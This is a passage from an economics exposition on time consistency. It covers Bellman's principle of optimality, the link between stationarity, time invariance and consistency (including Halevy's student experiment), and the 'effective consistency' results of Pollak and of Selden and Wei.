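2. The plan that takes a and then the best continuation was also available, so g(a, v*) cannot be more than g(a, v), the value of an optimal plan.
3. The two are therefore equal. Replacing the continuation with the best one leaves the value of the whole plan unchanged.
4. If g always rises with v, they can be equal only if v = v*, so the continuation was already the best.

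The third line is the weak principle, and the fourth is Bellman's. The weak principle is enough for backward calculation, which picks the best continuation at each stage and so finds an optimal plan, in this case 3, 8, 8. It simply misses other optimal plans. (Where the best value can only be approached and not reached, Furukawa and Iwamoto add a condition that limits how fast g can rise.)

Someone who chose 3, 3, 5 would switch at date 2 from the remaining 3, 5 to 8, 8. This violates time consistency because she was indifferent between the two plans at date 1 and now strictly prefers one, but the switch leaves her no worse off by her original ranking. She can avoid switching by breaking ties at date 1 in favour of the plan with the better continuation.

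Bellman's principle can also fail under expected utility, at events with zero probability. *An Informal Look at the Principle of Optimality* gives a counterexample in which an optimal policy includes a foolish action at such an event, and recommends relying on the optimality equations instead of the principle.

Another way to close the gap is to define optimality more strictly. *Dynamic Programming with Recursive Preferences* calls a policy optimal only if it is best from every state, including states it would never reach, so a policy with a poor continuation from any state isn't optimal. *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity* (2026) defines Bellman's principle as the statement that the optimal policies are exactly those that choose a best action in each state, judged by the true value function.

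Backward calculation can work even when a better continuation makes the whole plan worse. If g always falls as v rises, one can maximise the whole by minimising the continuation. Iwamoto (1977), in *The Second Principle of Optimality*, proved that the rest of an optimal policy then solves this reversed problem. The method helps with continued fractions, in which raising a denominator lowers the whole. But if v were the utility of a person's later self, that self would want to maximise what the plan minimises. A valid recursion therefore gives time consistency only if the later self also wants what the recursion selects.

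Risk causes a more serious problem for the worst-date rule. Suppose a person maximises the expected level of her worst date, has 5 at date 1, and at date 2 chooses between a sure 4 and an even chance of 0 or 10. At date 1 she plans to take the sure 4, because her lowest level would then be 4, while with the gamble it would be 0 or 5, an average of 2.5. If she forgets the 5 by date 2, she takes the gamble, because its expected value is 5. The expected value of the smaller of 5 and the date-2 level can differ from the smaller of 5 and the expected date-2 level, so Furukawa and Iwamoto restrict this rule to problems without risk. She can keep to her plan by remembering the lowest level so far.

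The rule can also fail without risk if well-being at one date depends on consumption at another. Ekeland and Lazrak mention work by Dasgupta in which each generation cares about its successors, and a planner who maximises the well-being of the worst-off generation is inconsistent. A planner who starts again at date 2 no longer counts the first generation's well-being, and so has one less reason to provide for the second generation.

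### Stationarity, time invariance and consistency

Nesting compares two given rankings. A further result concerns people who use the same formula at every date. Let c and c′ be two infinite consumption streams, let a be an amount consumed today, and consider three statements:

- A: today, the person prefers a followed by c to a followed by c′.
- B: today, she prefers c to c′, with each stream starting at once.
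- C: tomorrow, after consuming a, she prefers c to c′.

Time consistency means that A and C always agree, time invariance that B and C agree, and stationarity that A and B agree. Any two of these properties therefore imply the third. Halevy proved this for single dated payments, and Millner and Heal extended it to whole streams in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*. Time invariance also implies history independence, because the ranking tomorrow is the same whatever a was.

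A person who uses the same formula at every date is therefore consistent only if that formula is stationary. If it is not, she can be consistent only if the formula changes over time in the right way. Millner and Heal give the example of a group whose members all discount exponentially but at different rates. Each member is consistent, but a planner who always gives them equal weight is not. Suppose two members share a utility function and have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. At date 1, the planner values utility at date 3 at 1.06/1.40, or 76%, of utility at date 2. If the weights are still equal at date 2, that figure falls to 70%, and the planner revises the plan. To keep it at 76%, the planner must shift the weights to 64% for the patient member and 36% for the other.

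Halevy tested the three properties on first-year students at the University of British Columbia, who met every week and so could easily collect delayed payments. Each student chose between $100 on one date and various amounts from $99 to $110 a week later. At the start, they made these choices for payments that day and a week later, and for payments in weeks 4 and 5. In week 4, they chose again for payments that week and the next. They also answered the same questions for a tenth of the money. Comparing the amounts at which a student switched to the later payment shows which properties her choices satisfy.

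| Properties satisfied in the $100 choices | Main experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 (35%) | 22 (37%) |
| Time consistency only | 15 (13%) | 3 (5%) |
| Stationarity only | 25 (21%) | 12 (20%) |
| Time invariance only | 12 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
| None | 24 (21%) | 16 (27%) |
| Total | 117 | 59 |

By this count, 48% of the students in the main experiment were consistent, or 60% ignoring differences of up to $1. A coin toss decided whether the earlier or the later choice determined the payment, so a cautious student might have repeated her choice merely to reduce her risk. In the second experiment, which had a five-week gap, only the later choice determined the payment for the later period. There, 42% were consistent, or 56% ignoring differences of up to $1, so such hedging does not seem to explain much of the result.

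Only 3 of the 117 students and 5 of the 59 were time-invariant but more impatient about immediate rewards, as the standard model of present bias assumes. In the main experiment, 37 of the 61 inconsistent students did become more impatient when the payments became immediate. But 18 of those 37 had taken every immediate payment on at least one list, which suggests that some were short of cash. An unforeseen need for money can change a person's choices even if her original ranking had no flaw. The experiment shows that time invariance is a poor assumption for these students, but cannot fully separate changes in taste from changes in circumstances.

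### Inconsistent preferences, consistent behaviour

Pollak found in 1968 that with logarithmic utility a person can also disagree with her later self and still behave exactly like someone who is consistent. The person in the earlier example has 24 units and weights of 1 for the present and ½ for each of the next two dates. If her utility is instead u(c) = ln c, she plans to consume 12, 6 and 6. At date 2 the weights on the remaining dates are 1 and ½, so she divides the remaining 12 into 8 and 4.

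If she foresees this, she knows that she will consume two-thirds of the remainder w at date 2 and one-third at date 3. At date 1 the remainder is worth

½ ln(⅔w) + ½ ln(⅓w) = ln w + a constant.

The shares affect only the constant, so they do not change how much she wants to leave. She again consumes 12, and the naive and sophisticated people both consume 12, 8 and 4. A consistent person with fixed weights of 1, ⅔ and ⅓ would have planned the same consumption.

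Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, call behaviour effectively consistent when naive and sophisticated choice agree at all prices and incomes and one unchanging utility function explains both. They prove that effective consistency does not require logarithmic utility. Suppose both rankings depend on c₂ and c₃ only through the products g(c₁)c₂ and g(c₁)c₃, where g is an increasing function. With income y and a price p₁ for c₁, the person's budget for these products is g(c₁)(y − p₁c₁). The naive person chooses the c₁ that maximises this budget, however she intends to divide it. Selden and Wei prove that the sophisticated person chooses the same c₁.

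In the paper's main example, date-1 utility is (c₁c₂)^¼ + √(c₁c₃), so g(c₁) = c₁. With 24 units and equal prices, the consumer consumes 12 at date 1 and plans to consume about 0.9 at date 2 and 11.1 at date 3. If her later utility treats dates 2 and 3 alike and favours an even division, she will consume 6 at each instead. She would still choose 12 at date 1 if she foresaw this.

They also prove it for utilities of the form

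U₁ = f(c₁) + g₁(c₂) + c₃, U₂ = g₂(c₂) + c₃.

Here the choice of c₁ depends only on its price relative to that of c₃. If the person later wants more at date 2 than she planned, she takes all of the extra from date 3.

These examples contradict a theorem by Blackorby and colleagues that an ordinary utility function can explain sophisticated choices only if the preferences are consistent. Selden and Wei conjecture that such a function exists exactly when naive and sophisticated choices agree, but have not proved it.

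Effective consistency protects a person from traders who might exploit her changes of mind, because she behaves in the market as a consistent person would. However, it does not give her the plan she wanted. In the logarithmic example, she would give up 2.9% of her consumption at every date to commit to the plan 12, 6, 6.

Restricting the available plans can do more, because the person may then carry out the plan she made. Under the date-by-date rule, the condition on asset returns found by Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) has this effect. Removing all risk is a simpler restriction. Without risk, someone who applies a curve to lifetime utility, or a variance penalty or rank-dependent weights to a discounted sum, no longer disagrees with her later self.

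The available opportunities also determine whether an observer can detect inconsistency. In standard saving models with a fixed rate of return, people with non-constant discount rates can behave as if their discount rate were constant. Ekeland and Lazrak find that this no longer holds when the return on capital depends on how much capital the economy has.

An observer may also learn more from records of what people buy than from records of what they consume. Suppose the person in the logarithmic example can buy bonds at date 1 that pay out at date 2 or date 3. If she is naive, she buys six of each, and at date 2 she sells two of the longer bonds. A consistent person who consumes 12, 8, 4 buys eight of the shorter bonds and four of the longer, and never needs to trade again. Selden and Wei show that an observer who sees these bond holdings can tell the two apart, even though their consumption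 is identical.
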